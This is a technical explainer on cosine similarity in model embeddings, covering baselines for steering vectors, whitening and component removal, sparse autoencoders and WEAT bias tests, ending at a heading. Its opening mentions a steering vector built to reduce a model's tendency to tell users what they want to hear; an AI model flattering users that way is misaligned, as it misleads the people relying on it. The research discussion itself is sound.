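Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured chance cosines directly for a steering vector in Qwen3-14B. The vector was a mean difference over 128 contrasting pairs, intended to make the model less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three types:

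| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal components of the activations | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Built from the same pairs, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

If the steering vector lay entirely within eight dimensions, the standard deviation for random directions in those dimensions would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The observed 0.338 implies that about 90% of the vector's squared length lies in eight of the roughly 5,000 dimensions.

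The directions with random signs are the closest imitation of the real vector, because they use the same texts and the same procedure. Luo and colleagues explain why their cosines are so large. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the direction of the average difference. The standard deviation of the cosine is then approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For this steering vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 sets of vectors from two related families of Qwen models, the standard deviation was at least 0.44.

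Unequal variance is only one source of these large cosines. Even in a perfectly even space, if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, A would be 1, and random signs would always produce that vector or its opposite. A high A can therefore mean that the concept corresponds to a similar difference across pairs.

The choice of baseline affected whether the steering vector's average effect counted as significant. With side effects on neutral text held equal, the vector changed the model's behavior more, on average, than all 640 of the evenly spread and top-eight directions. But four of the 320 directions with random signs had a larger average effect, so the vector narrowly missed the significance threshold against that baseline. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so it was in effect being compared with slightly altered copies of itself, and failing that comparison is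 weak evidence against it. Beating evenly spread directions is also only weak evidence that the effect is specific to the intended concept. The full test, which Luo and colleagues had set in advance, also looked at the examples on which steering worked worst. On those examples the vector clearly failed against all three types of random direction, so it would have failed the full test with any of these baselines.

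Cosines also need an upper reference point, because two estimates of the same concept rarely reach 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) split ten speakers into two halves and used each half's recordings to estimate emotion directions in a speech model. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one half and surprise from the other had 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had 0.59. Sadness was easier to distinguish, since the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. When the directions came from all ten speakers, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices. Comparing the cosine of 0.60 between anger and surprise only with 1/√d would show that the two are related, but not that these directions barely distinguish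 them.

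## How do centering, component removal and whitening work, and what do they cost?

Every general correction is computed from a reference sample of embeddings with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Centering uses only the mean. The other corrections also change the variances, either coordinate by coordinate or along the sample's principal components. If Σ = UΛUᵀ, the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the principal components, and the diagonal entries λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Λ are the variances along them.

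The four invented film reviews show how much the choice of correction matters. The table below compares the long positive review with one of the same length and one with the same sentiment.

| Correction | Formula | Cosine with long negative review | Cosine with short positive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Centering | x − μ | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Standardizing | (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ for each coordinate j | 0.58 | −0.58 |
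| Removing the top component | (x − μ) − (u₁·(x − μ))u₁ | −1 | 1 |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the top component reverses the result of centering. Reviews with the same sentiment now look alike, and reviews of the same length look opposite. Every row uses the same reviews, so the similarity of two embeddings depends on which correction is chosen.

### Subtracting the mean and the top components

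Centering discards only the position of the cloud relative to the origin, and anyone who has stored μ can add it back.

All-but-the-top, the method that Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors, subtracts the mean and then the parts of each vector v that lie along the first D principal components:

v′ = v − μ − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_D·v)u_D

"All-but-the-Top" suggests setting D, the number of removed components, to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions, or 3 for a typical 300-dimensional word vector. Its formula subtracts the mean μ from each vector v but computes the projections from the original v, so all processed vectors share an offset of −uᵢ·μ along each removed component uᵢ. Computing the projections from v − μ, as in the table, avoids this offset.

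Component removal is irreversible unless the removed parts are stored, because two embeddings that differ only along a removed component become identical. Mu and Viswanath justify the loss by showing that the top two components of word vectors largely track word frequency. In other data, removing the top component could remove the concept under study, such as sentiment in reviews whose embeddings form two tight clusters.

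### Standardizing and whitening

Standardizing gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It doesn't change the correlations between coordinates, so the correlation between the two film-review coordinates stays at 0.71. Rotating the embeddings first would change the result, because standardizing depends on the axes. It therefore suits models in which a few individual coordinates dominate.

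Whitening removes the correlations as well. It computes z = W(x − μ), where W can be any matrix that satisfies WΣWᵀ = I. Two choices are common:

PCA whitening: W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

ZCA whitening: W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

PCA whitening rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) does the same, then rotates the result back toward the original axes. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that ZCA stays closest to the original data, so people can still recognize a ZCA-whitened photograph but not a PCA-whitened one. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) describes other versions, including one based on a triangular matrix and two that standardize the coordinates first.

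All of these versions of whitening give the same cosines. A ZCA-whitened vector is the PCA-whitened vector multiplied by U, which is a rotation (or a rotation with a reflection) and so preserves lengths and angles. More generally, WΣWᵀ = I implies that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The dot product of embeddings a and b after whitening is therefore (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(b − μ) for every choice of W.

Whitening preserves constant offsets and is reversible as long as no direction has zero variance, but later cosines no longer reflect the relative sizes of the variances. Suppose a centered cloud has variances of 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If the second coordinate carries a concept, the whitened cosine now reflects it.

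Whitening also amplifies noise. If a third coordinate contains only noise, with a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies it by 100. The vectors (10, 1, 0.01) and (10, 1, −0.01) differ only in noise, and their cosine is almost exactly 1. After whitening, they become (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and their cosine falls to 0.33.

A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to every variance:

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

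*Isotropy Matters* (2024) calls this Soft-ZCA and uses ε to set the strength of the whitening. A component with variance λ ends up with variance λ / (λ + ε), which is close to 1 if λ is much larger than ε and close to 0 if λ is much smaller. With ε = 0.01, the cosine of the noisy pair returns to 0.99, while (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) stay nearly perpendicular. If ε is much larger than every variance, all directions shrink by about the same factor and the cosines approach those of plain centering.

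Another remedy is to keep only the components with the largest variance, unlike all-but-the-top, which removes the strongest directions. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes this option, which also reduces the space needed to store the vectors and the computation needed to search them.

### Which embeddings should supply the mean and covariance?

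A correction removes whatever the reference sample has in common. Mu and Viswanath contrast their method, which takes its components from the whole vocabulary, with an earlier one that takes the top component from the sentences of a single dataset. For a set of headlines, that component may encode what all news stories share. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) deliberately removed a shared "domain direction" that dominated the cosines between embeddings of 120,323 transportation research papers. This made differences within the field easier to see, but the corrected embeddings would be poorly suited to telling transportation papers from biology papers. Some researchers use other reference samples, taking the covariance from a model's unembedding vectors or computing separate means for images and text.

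The effect of removing the first principal component depends just as much on the layer and the tokens used. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this component holds 93–94% of the variance at an early and a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B but only 11% at the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the component's share from 97% to 3%, so a correction fitted to all tokens mostly corrects for those first tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without first tokens.

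### Similarity benchmarks

Whitening became popular as a way to improve BERT's sentence embeddings. *Uncovering Customer Issues through Topological Natural Language Analysis* (2024) recounts that these embeddings, when compared by cosine, did worse on many similarity tasks than older word vectors such as GloVe. BERT-flow (2020) trained an extra network to even out the embeddings. BERT-whitening (2021) and *WhiteningBERT* (2021) replaced that network with the PCA formula, which needs no training.

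Mu and Viswanath had earlier tested all-but-the-top on word vectors. On seven sets of word pairs, it raised the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings by an average of 1.7 points. It helped in 13 of 14 comparisons, and the exception was GloVe on a small, old dataset, where the correlation fell by 2.6 points. When they clustered words into categories, word2vec's scores rose by 3 to 10 points, but GloVe's improved on only one of three datasets. Analogy scores rose by only 0.4 points, because subtracting one word vector from another already cancels the mean.

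Ono and colleagues tested ZCA whitening on seven models. They computed the covariance matrix from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and set ε = 0.001. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings before and after whitening, for word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B). The last two models are BERT and its variant RoBERTa with additional contrastive training.

| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Word pairs | Sentence pairs |
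|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.79 |

GPT-2, which has the most uneven embeddings, gained by far the most from whitening. The contrastive models' scores did not improve significantly on words and fell on sentences. Their sentence scores without whitening were still far above GPT-2's score with it, so whitening does not replace training a model to compare sentences.

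Ono and colleagues suspect that the contrastive models performed worse after whitening because Wikipedia differs from the text those models were trained on. Contrastive training may also have already adjusted the variances to make cosines informative, and whitening may have reversed that adjustment. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) reports results that fit the second explanation. Whitening improved sentence similarity for plain BERT and LLaMA but lowered it for an OpenAI embedding model and for versions of BERT and LLaMA fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings.

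The two papers report conflicting results for plain BERT, whose sentence score fell in Ono and colleagues' test. Forooghi and colleagues' algorithm computes the mean and covariance from the same embeddings it transforms, while Ono and colleagues computed them from Wikipedia. That difference could explain the conflict. Refitting Ono and colleagues' correction on the benchmark's own sentences would test this explanation.

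### Why does whitening hurt classification?

For classification, Forooghi and colleagues' results were nearly all negative. They trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings from eight models and seven datasets, with and without whitening, and averaged over five versions of whitening. Accuracy rose in only one of 56 comparisons, by 0.14 points. The losses were much greater for models with more dimensions:

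| Dimensions | Models | Average loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | BERT and three fine-tuned versions | 2.5 to 4.1 points |
| 1,536 | OpenAI embedding model | 7.2 points |
| 4,096 | LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and a fine-tuned version | 13.9 to 15.2 points |

Any linear classifier on the original embeddings has an equivalent on the whitened ones, so the losses in performance must come from how the classifier learns from limited data. Gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, which helps if the labels depend mostly on those directions. Whitening removes this advantage by giving every direction the same variance, which also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

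A small sample makes this worse. With n reference embeddings in d dimensions and n ≤ d, the covariance matrix has at most n − 1 directions with any variance. If the embeddings use all n − 1 of them, whitening within those directions gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(n − 1), so near-duplicates become as dissimilar as opposites. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that, for a network whose first layer is fully connected, the dot products between examples are the only information in the inputs that can help it generalize. Whitening with n ≤ d makes those dot products the same for every pair.

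When n is somewhat larger than d, the problem is milder but still serious. If the data are normally distributed with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the variances measured along the sample's principal components range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 10,664 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.14 to 2.6. Whitening divides the variance along each component by its measured value, so new embeddings have about seven times the intended variance along the weakest component.

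Those numbers are for LLaMA on the largest of Forooghi and colleagues' datasets, where accuracy fell by 11 points. It fell by about 10 points on the two other datasets with more than 10,000 sentences, and by almost 30 on two smaller ones, with 3,777 and 5,956 examples. On the smallest, with 1,513 examples, it fell by only 5 points, but it started at just 72%. None of the five versions added a constant ε to the variances. The results are therefore strong evidence against full whitening with small samples, but weaker evidence against a regularized version fitted to a large corpus.

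### Whitening before sparse autoencoders

The most active recent use of whitening is in training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, so directions with large variance have more influence on what the network learns.

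Some preprocessing is common. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), for example, standardizes each coordinate using statistics from 50,000 activations. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested full PCA whitening on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared ReLU autoencoders, whose training penalizes large feature values, with Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest.

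| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selective removal of one concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made single features better detectors in both designs but made reconstruction somewhat worse. The last two rows measure whether deleting features affects the intended concept and leaves others unchanged. Sarawatula and Klindt report gains of 54% and 372% for ReLU on these measures, but ReLU started from low scores and still scored below unwhitened Top-K. The changes for Top-K were not significant.

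They suggest that reconstruction suffers because the autoencoder uses capacity on noisy directions. That doesn't fit their training method very well. They undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so an error in a direction with little variance still adds little to the loss. Amplified noise in the encoder's input, which could activate the wrong features, seems a more likely cause. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried whitening in the loss itself, which gives noisy directions equal weight. Its measure of damage to later readouts got about 12% worse.

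Delisle and Tan compared whitening with removal of the first principal component. In the middle layers of many models, a few massive activations make this component so large that it hides poor reconstruction of everything else. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. They also ranked features by how much deleting them hurt the model's predictions. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 reappeared in another training run with different random starting weights.

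Their remedy, called bypass, removes the first component before training and adds it back to the autoencoder's output. With bypass, the share of recurring top features rose to between 73% and 99.5%. Removing one component was enough. In a test on Pythia-160M, the share rose from 4% to 86% after one removal and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed up to 50. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component is small, 96% of the top features recurred without any correction, and bypass did not improve the share.

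Whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and bypass reduced it by 37.6% with the same number of stored values. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed that error by less than 2%. Whitening raised the total error in all four models and more than doubled it in Qwen. About three quarters of the whitened autoencoder's error in Qwen lay along the first component, which bypass stores exactly.

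The similar gains in Qwen may be due to the choice of ε. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. Qwen's other 3,583 directions together account for about 0.1% of the variance, so ε is roughly 300 times the variance of an average one. With ε this large, the formula drastically shrinks the first component and scales most of the others by nearly the same factor, so whitening here is closer to removing the first component than to equalizing the variance of all of them.

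Some researchers now whiten by default. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained all their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on whitened activations. One of these, a standard design, matched the single-feature accuracy of Google's published Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were trained on 160 times as much text without this whitening. But the designs also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much whitening contributed.

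### What structure survives whitening?

Whitened embeddings have equal variance in every direction, but they can still have structure. For example, a cloud in which most points lie near one of two perpendicular axes looks like a plus sign, but it can have the same covariance matrix as a round cloud. The two clouds differ only in higher-order statistics, such as how often a coordinate takes extreme values.

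Independent component analysis (ICA) uses these statistics to find the axes. It usually whitens the data first, but whitening alone can't identify the axes because whitened data stay white under every rotation. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. Mixtures of independent quantities tend toward a bell curve, so in practice ICA looks for coordinates whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible.

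Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied this method to word vectors. Many of the resulting axes had a recognizable meaning, and a few were often enough to describe a word. "Ferrari" had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. They also ran ICA separately on 50,000 words in each of seven languages and matched the axes afterwards. Axes for first names, ships, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven, and the matches were much clearer than those between principal components. They found similar correspondences between word vectors and BERT, and between word vectors and image models.

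ICA rotates the whitened embeddings, which doesn't change the cosine similarity between any two of them. Similarity scores are therefore the same on PCA's axes as on ICA's, even if only ICA's axes correspond to concepts.

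## Do bias tests on word embeddings give different results after whitening?

Social scientists use embeddings to measure stereotypes in text, for example by checking whether women's names lie closer to family words than men's names do. These tests usually rely on cosine similarity, so uneven embeddings could distort them. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Whitening changed whether 22 of the 70 results were significant.

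### How the Word Embedding Association Test works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People are much faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way around. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

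Each test has two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The score of a target word w is a difference of cosines:

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

The effect size compares the scores of the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

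With target sets of equal size, d ranges from −2 to 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. A permutation test repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new sets. The p-value is the share of reshuffles that give a larger difference than the real sets. The test is one-sided, so only an association in the expected direction can be significant.

Caliskan and colleagues found significant effects in all ten of their tests on GloVe vectors, with effect sizes (d) between 1.06 and 1.81. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50, while an experiment with 32 people had given 1.35. They warn against comparing WEAT effect sizes directly with those from human experiments, because the subjects in WEAT are words rather than people.

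### What cancels and what doesn't

In an earlier draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) acknowledged that distances between embeddings have no intuitive interpretation, but argued that this was not a problem because the test depends only on relative closeness.

An offset shared by all the word vectors barely changes the effect size d. If all the residuals have the same length and are perpendicular to the mean, the offset shrinks the differences between cosines by the same factor. The numerator and denominator of d then shrink together, so d stays the same. A model whose random words have an average cosine of 0.99 could therefore give the same effect size before and after centering.

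Unequal variance is different. If we scale every word vector to unit length and write x̄, ȳ, ā and b̄ for the averages of the four sets, the top of the formula becomes

(x̄ − ȳ)·(ā − b̄)

This is the dot product of two mean differences, with one term for each direction. A dominant direction adds a large term only if the target sets differ along it and the attribute sets do too.

Suppose instruments are 0.1 higher than weapons along a direction for pleasantness, and pleasant words are 0.1 higher than unpleasant ones. That direction contributes the product of these differences, 0.01. Along a dominant direction for word frequency, instruments are 0.3 lower than weapons and pleasant words are 0.1 higher than unpleasant ones, which contributes −0.03. The total is −0.02, so weapons seem more pleasant than instruments. Dividing every word's frequency coordinate by 10 would shrink that direction's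 contribution to −0.0003 and restore the expected sign. With other word sets, the frequency direction could inflate a real association or create a false one.

A dominant direction can also hide an association. If the attribute sets differ along that direction and the target words within each set vary widely along it, the standard deviation of the scores rises and the effect size d falls.

### Seventy results before and after whitening

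Ono and colleagues tested GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the two contrastive models from their similarity benchmarks. For the transformers, they represented each word by averaging its final-layer vectors across up to 20 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They computed the ZCA whitening from sentences for the transformers and from single words for GloVe and word2vec.

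After whitening, 12 results lost significance and 10 gained it. The other 48 kept their status, but 16 of those were not significant either time. The total number of significant results barely changed, from 44 to 42, though the balance between topics did:

| Topic | Results | Significant before | Lost | Gained | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, instruments and weapons | 14 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
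| Race | 21 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Gender | 21 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Mental and physical illness | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Age | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The race tests measure whether European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are. Two of the three use names from a hiring experiment, in which applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The illness test measures whether mental illness is closer to words for "temporary" and physical illness to words for "permanent". Some individual effect sizes changed drastically:

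| Model and test | d before | d after | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instruments and weapons | −0.87 | 1.05 | gained |
| GPT-2, mental and physical illness | −0.01 | 1.55 | gained |
| BERT, names from the hiring experiment | 1.19 | 0.31 | lost |
| word2vec, math and arts with male and female terms | 0.97 | 0.09 | lost |
| Contrastive RoBERTa, instruments and weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 | lost |
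| Contrastive BERT, names from the original race test | 0.50 | 0.32 | lost |
| GPT-2, names from the original race test | 1.24 | 0.57 | kept |
| RoBERTa, science and arts with male and female terms | −0.28 | 0.50 | never significant |

The first row shows a reversal, although it counts as a gain in the one-sided test. GPT-2's original p-value was 0.9993, so a test in the opposite direction would have found weapons significantly more pleasant than instruments. Ono and colleagues understate the problem when they describe the expected association as absent from the original embeddings.

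A count of changes in significance can include small shifts in effect size and miss larger ones. Five of the 22 changes involved shifts in d of less than 0.5, such as contrastive BERT's drop from 0.50 to 0.32. GPT-2's larger drop on the same names isn't counted because it didn't change whether the result was significant. But most of the changes were substantial, and 30 of the 70 effect sizes moved by more than 0.5.

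RoBERTa's embeddings are among the most uneven of the seven models, yet only one of its ten results gained or lost significance after whitening. Ono and colleagues conclude that the severity of anisotropy doesn't fully predict how often results change. However, four of RoBERTa's effect sizes moved by more than 0.5, and three of these were not significant before or after whitening. Ono and colleagues also describe RoBERTa's three race results as stably significant, but two of them were not significant before or after whitening.

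Average cosine would be a poor predictor of how much whitening changes a model's results, because it mainly reflects the offset, which largely cancels in WEAT. Word2vec has the lowest average cosine of the seven models, but three of its results lost significance after whitening. Ono and colleagues report only full whitening. Running the tests with centering alone would separate the effect of the offset from that of unequal variance.

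### Is the whitened result more accurate?

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2. Besides the large gain on WordSim-353, whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.10 to 0.41 on SimLex-999, another set of word pairs. After whitening, GPT-2 also showed the expected associations for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. These associations are among the most reliable findings in psychology.

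The lost race effects weaken the argument that whitening helps because it recovers known associations. Psychologists have found the race association in people too, so if a match with human data counts in favor of whitening, losing that association should count against it. Ono and colleagues treat the absence of the flower and weapon effects before whitening as a distortion that whitening repaired, and the lost race effects as overestimates that it corrected. Treating the two cases differently requires an independent reason to think the original race effects were inflated.

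Because of word frequency, whitening could change the race test more than the flower and insect test. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the training text, and the remaining ones may still be rarer than the European American names. If pleasant and unpleasant words also differ in frequency, a dominant frequency direction would add to the race effect, and whitening would shrink that contribution. The flower and insect test uses nearly the same attribute words, but its target sets may be better matched in frequency.

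Noise could produce the same losses. Rare names have less reliable embeddings, and whitening amplifies directions with little variance, where noise can outweigh information. If noise is the cause, whitening is hiding a real association. Neither explanation accounts for the growth of all six race effects in RoBERTa and its contrastive version. Repeating the tests with names matched for frequency would help distinguish the two explanations.

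Whitening changed the status of seven of the contrastive models' 20 bias results, but the benchmarks give no reason to prefer the whitened results for these models. One of the lost results was contrastive RoBERTa's association of instruments with pleasantness, the kind of well-established finding that whitening recovered in GPT-2. For word2vec, whitening slightly lowered scores on WordSim-353 and sentence similarity but slightly raised the score on SimLex-999. Sentence similarity is less relevant than word similarity here because WEAT compares words.

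Whitening may also fit the test words poorly. For the transformers, the mean and covariance come from sentences, while each test word is an average over up to 20 contexts. Averaging removes much of the variation from context, so the word vectors probably have a different covariance. Ono and colleagues confirmed that whitening brought the average cosine close to 0 for randomly sampled vectors from WikiText-103, but this doesn't guarantee the same result for the averaged test words. They note that they didn't test other reference texts or other values of the constant ε.

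None of these results directly overturns the 2017 findings. The whitening study used 100-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens, whereas Caliskan and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained on 840 billion. Even with these smaller vectors, only one of ten results lost significance after whitening, though the other two race effects fell from 1.32 to 0.81.

### Objections that whitening doesn't answer

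Some criticism of WEAT has little to do with anisotropy. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) object to scaling the vectors to unit length. They call a word unbiased between "male" and "female" if swapping its co-occurrence statistics with the two words would change nothing. In an idealized word2vec or GloVe model, such a word has the same dot product with both attribute vectors. But the length of a word's vector depends on the word's frequency, and cosine similarity divides by that length. If both dot products are 2, the target vector has length 1, and the attribute vectors have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the word appears biased only because one attribute is more frequent than the other.

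Whitening can make this worse by their definition, because a word with equal dot products before whitening may have unequal ones afterwards. Their proof assumes that the embeddings reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly, and it doesn't cover transformers such as GPT-2. But for word2vec and GloVe, it gives reason to doubt that equal variance makes an association more accurate.

The effect size, d, can also be large even when the underlying differences are small, because it is divided by the spread of the scores. With one word in each set, d is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0. Two target words can be arranged in only two ways, and the test counts only arrangements with a strictly larger difference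 than the observed one, so the p-value is always 0 when the observed difference is positive. The standard tests have at least six words in each set, which makes them much less fragile, but they still divide by the spread of the scores.

*ML-EAT* addresses this by reporting three levels of detail: the usual effect size, a separate effect size for each target set, and the cosines between each target set and each attribute set. Wolfe and colleagues found large effect sizes in GloVe that came from tiny differences in cosine. They also use the cosines to check for anisotropy, since values close to 1 suggest that the embeddings form a narrow cone. That check would detect the anisotropy in GPT-2, but it could also flag a harmless offset and miss unequal variance in a centered space.

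### Checking against something outside the embeddings

Similarity benchmarks test whether cosines reflect meaning in general, not whether they measure bias correctly. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT was first used to show that embeddings reproduce psychological findings. Researchers later used it to predict bias in applications, which requires separate evidence. Ono and colleagues leave open whether whitening improves such predictions and recommend reporting both the original and the whitened results.

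Some of the associations can be checked against outside data. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes another association measure for language models, uses human pleasantness ratings of 399 words. Either dataset could show whether whitening brings the scores of individual words closer to the outside measurements, without relying on a significance threshold. For word2vec, associations in the embeddings can also be compared with those in the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated that "nurse" had a female association of 0.19 in the text and 1.05 in the embeddings, while randomly chosen neutral words were, on average, no more gendered in the embeddings than in the text.

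## Does whitening reveal how concepts are arranged, or produce the arrangement?

Similarity benchmarks and bias tests measure the results of whitening. There is also a theoretical argument for whitening, that applying it to a language model's unembedding vectors should make independent concepts perpendicular. After whitening, most independent concepts are nearly perpendicular, but so are categories made of random words.

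### Why training doesn't fix the angles

Suppose we apply an invertible matrix A to the unembedding vector γ(y) of every token y, add a constant vector β, and undo A in the final activation λ(x):

g(y) = Aγ(y) + β

l(x) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ(x)

Each token's score changes from λ(x)·γ(y) to l(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) + l(x)·β. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that training can't determine which inner product, and therefore which set of angles, is meaningful.

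For example, let the direction from male to female be (1, 0) and the direction from English to French be (1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.71. The map that turns (a, b) into (a − b, b) changes them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The compensating map turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 3). The activation's dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3 both before and after the change.

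Training also involves initial weights, an optimizer and often weight decay, which can all favor some coordinates over others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) links linear representations to the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Raw angles could therefore still be meaningful, but the training objective alone doesn't guarantee it.

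### The causal inner product

Any inner product of two vectors a and b can be written as aᵀMb for some matrix M. Park and colleagues choose M based on meaning, by requiring causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. They call the result a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

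It also turns a concept's unembedding direction γ̄_W into a steering vector, λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W. Steering with this vector should leave a separable concept Z unchanged, so λ̄_W·γ̄_Z must be 0. Substituting Mγ̄_W for λ̄_W gives γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0, which means γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are perpendicular under M.

To find M, Park and colleagues assume that the two steering vectors give uncorrelated scores to tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, the covariance of the two scores is

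γ̄_WᵀMΣMγ̄_Z

Choosing M = Σ⁻¹ reduces the covariance between the scores to γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z, so the scores are uncorrelated exactly when the directions are perpendicular under this inner product. The inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening.

The assumption allows other choices of M. In d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d separable concepts perpendicular imposes only d(d − 1)/2 constraints. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for settling the remaining d degrees of freedom. These don't affect the right angles between the separable concepts, but they do affect other angles, so the cosine between two related concepts depends partly on an arbitrary choice. For example, if p and q are perpendicular, the cosine between p + q and p − q is 0 when p and q are equally long and 0.6 when p is twice as long as q.

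As a check, Park and colleagues plotted the scores of all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The scores for gender and language were uncorrelated, while those for two related verb endings were correlated. But when M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance of the scores equals the inner product of the directions, so the plot can't test the assumption independently of the angles between them.

### LLaMA-2 and Gemma under two inner products

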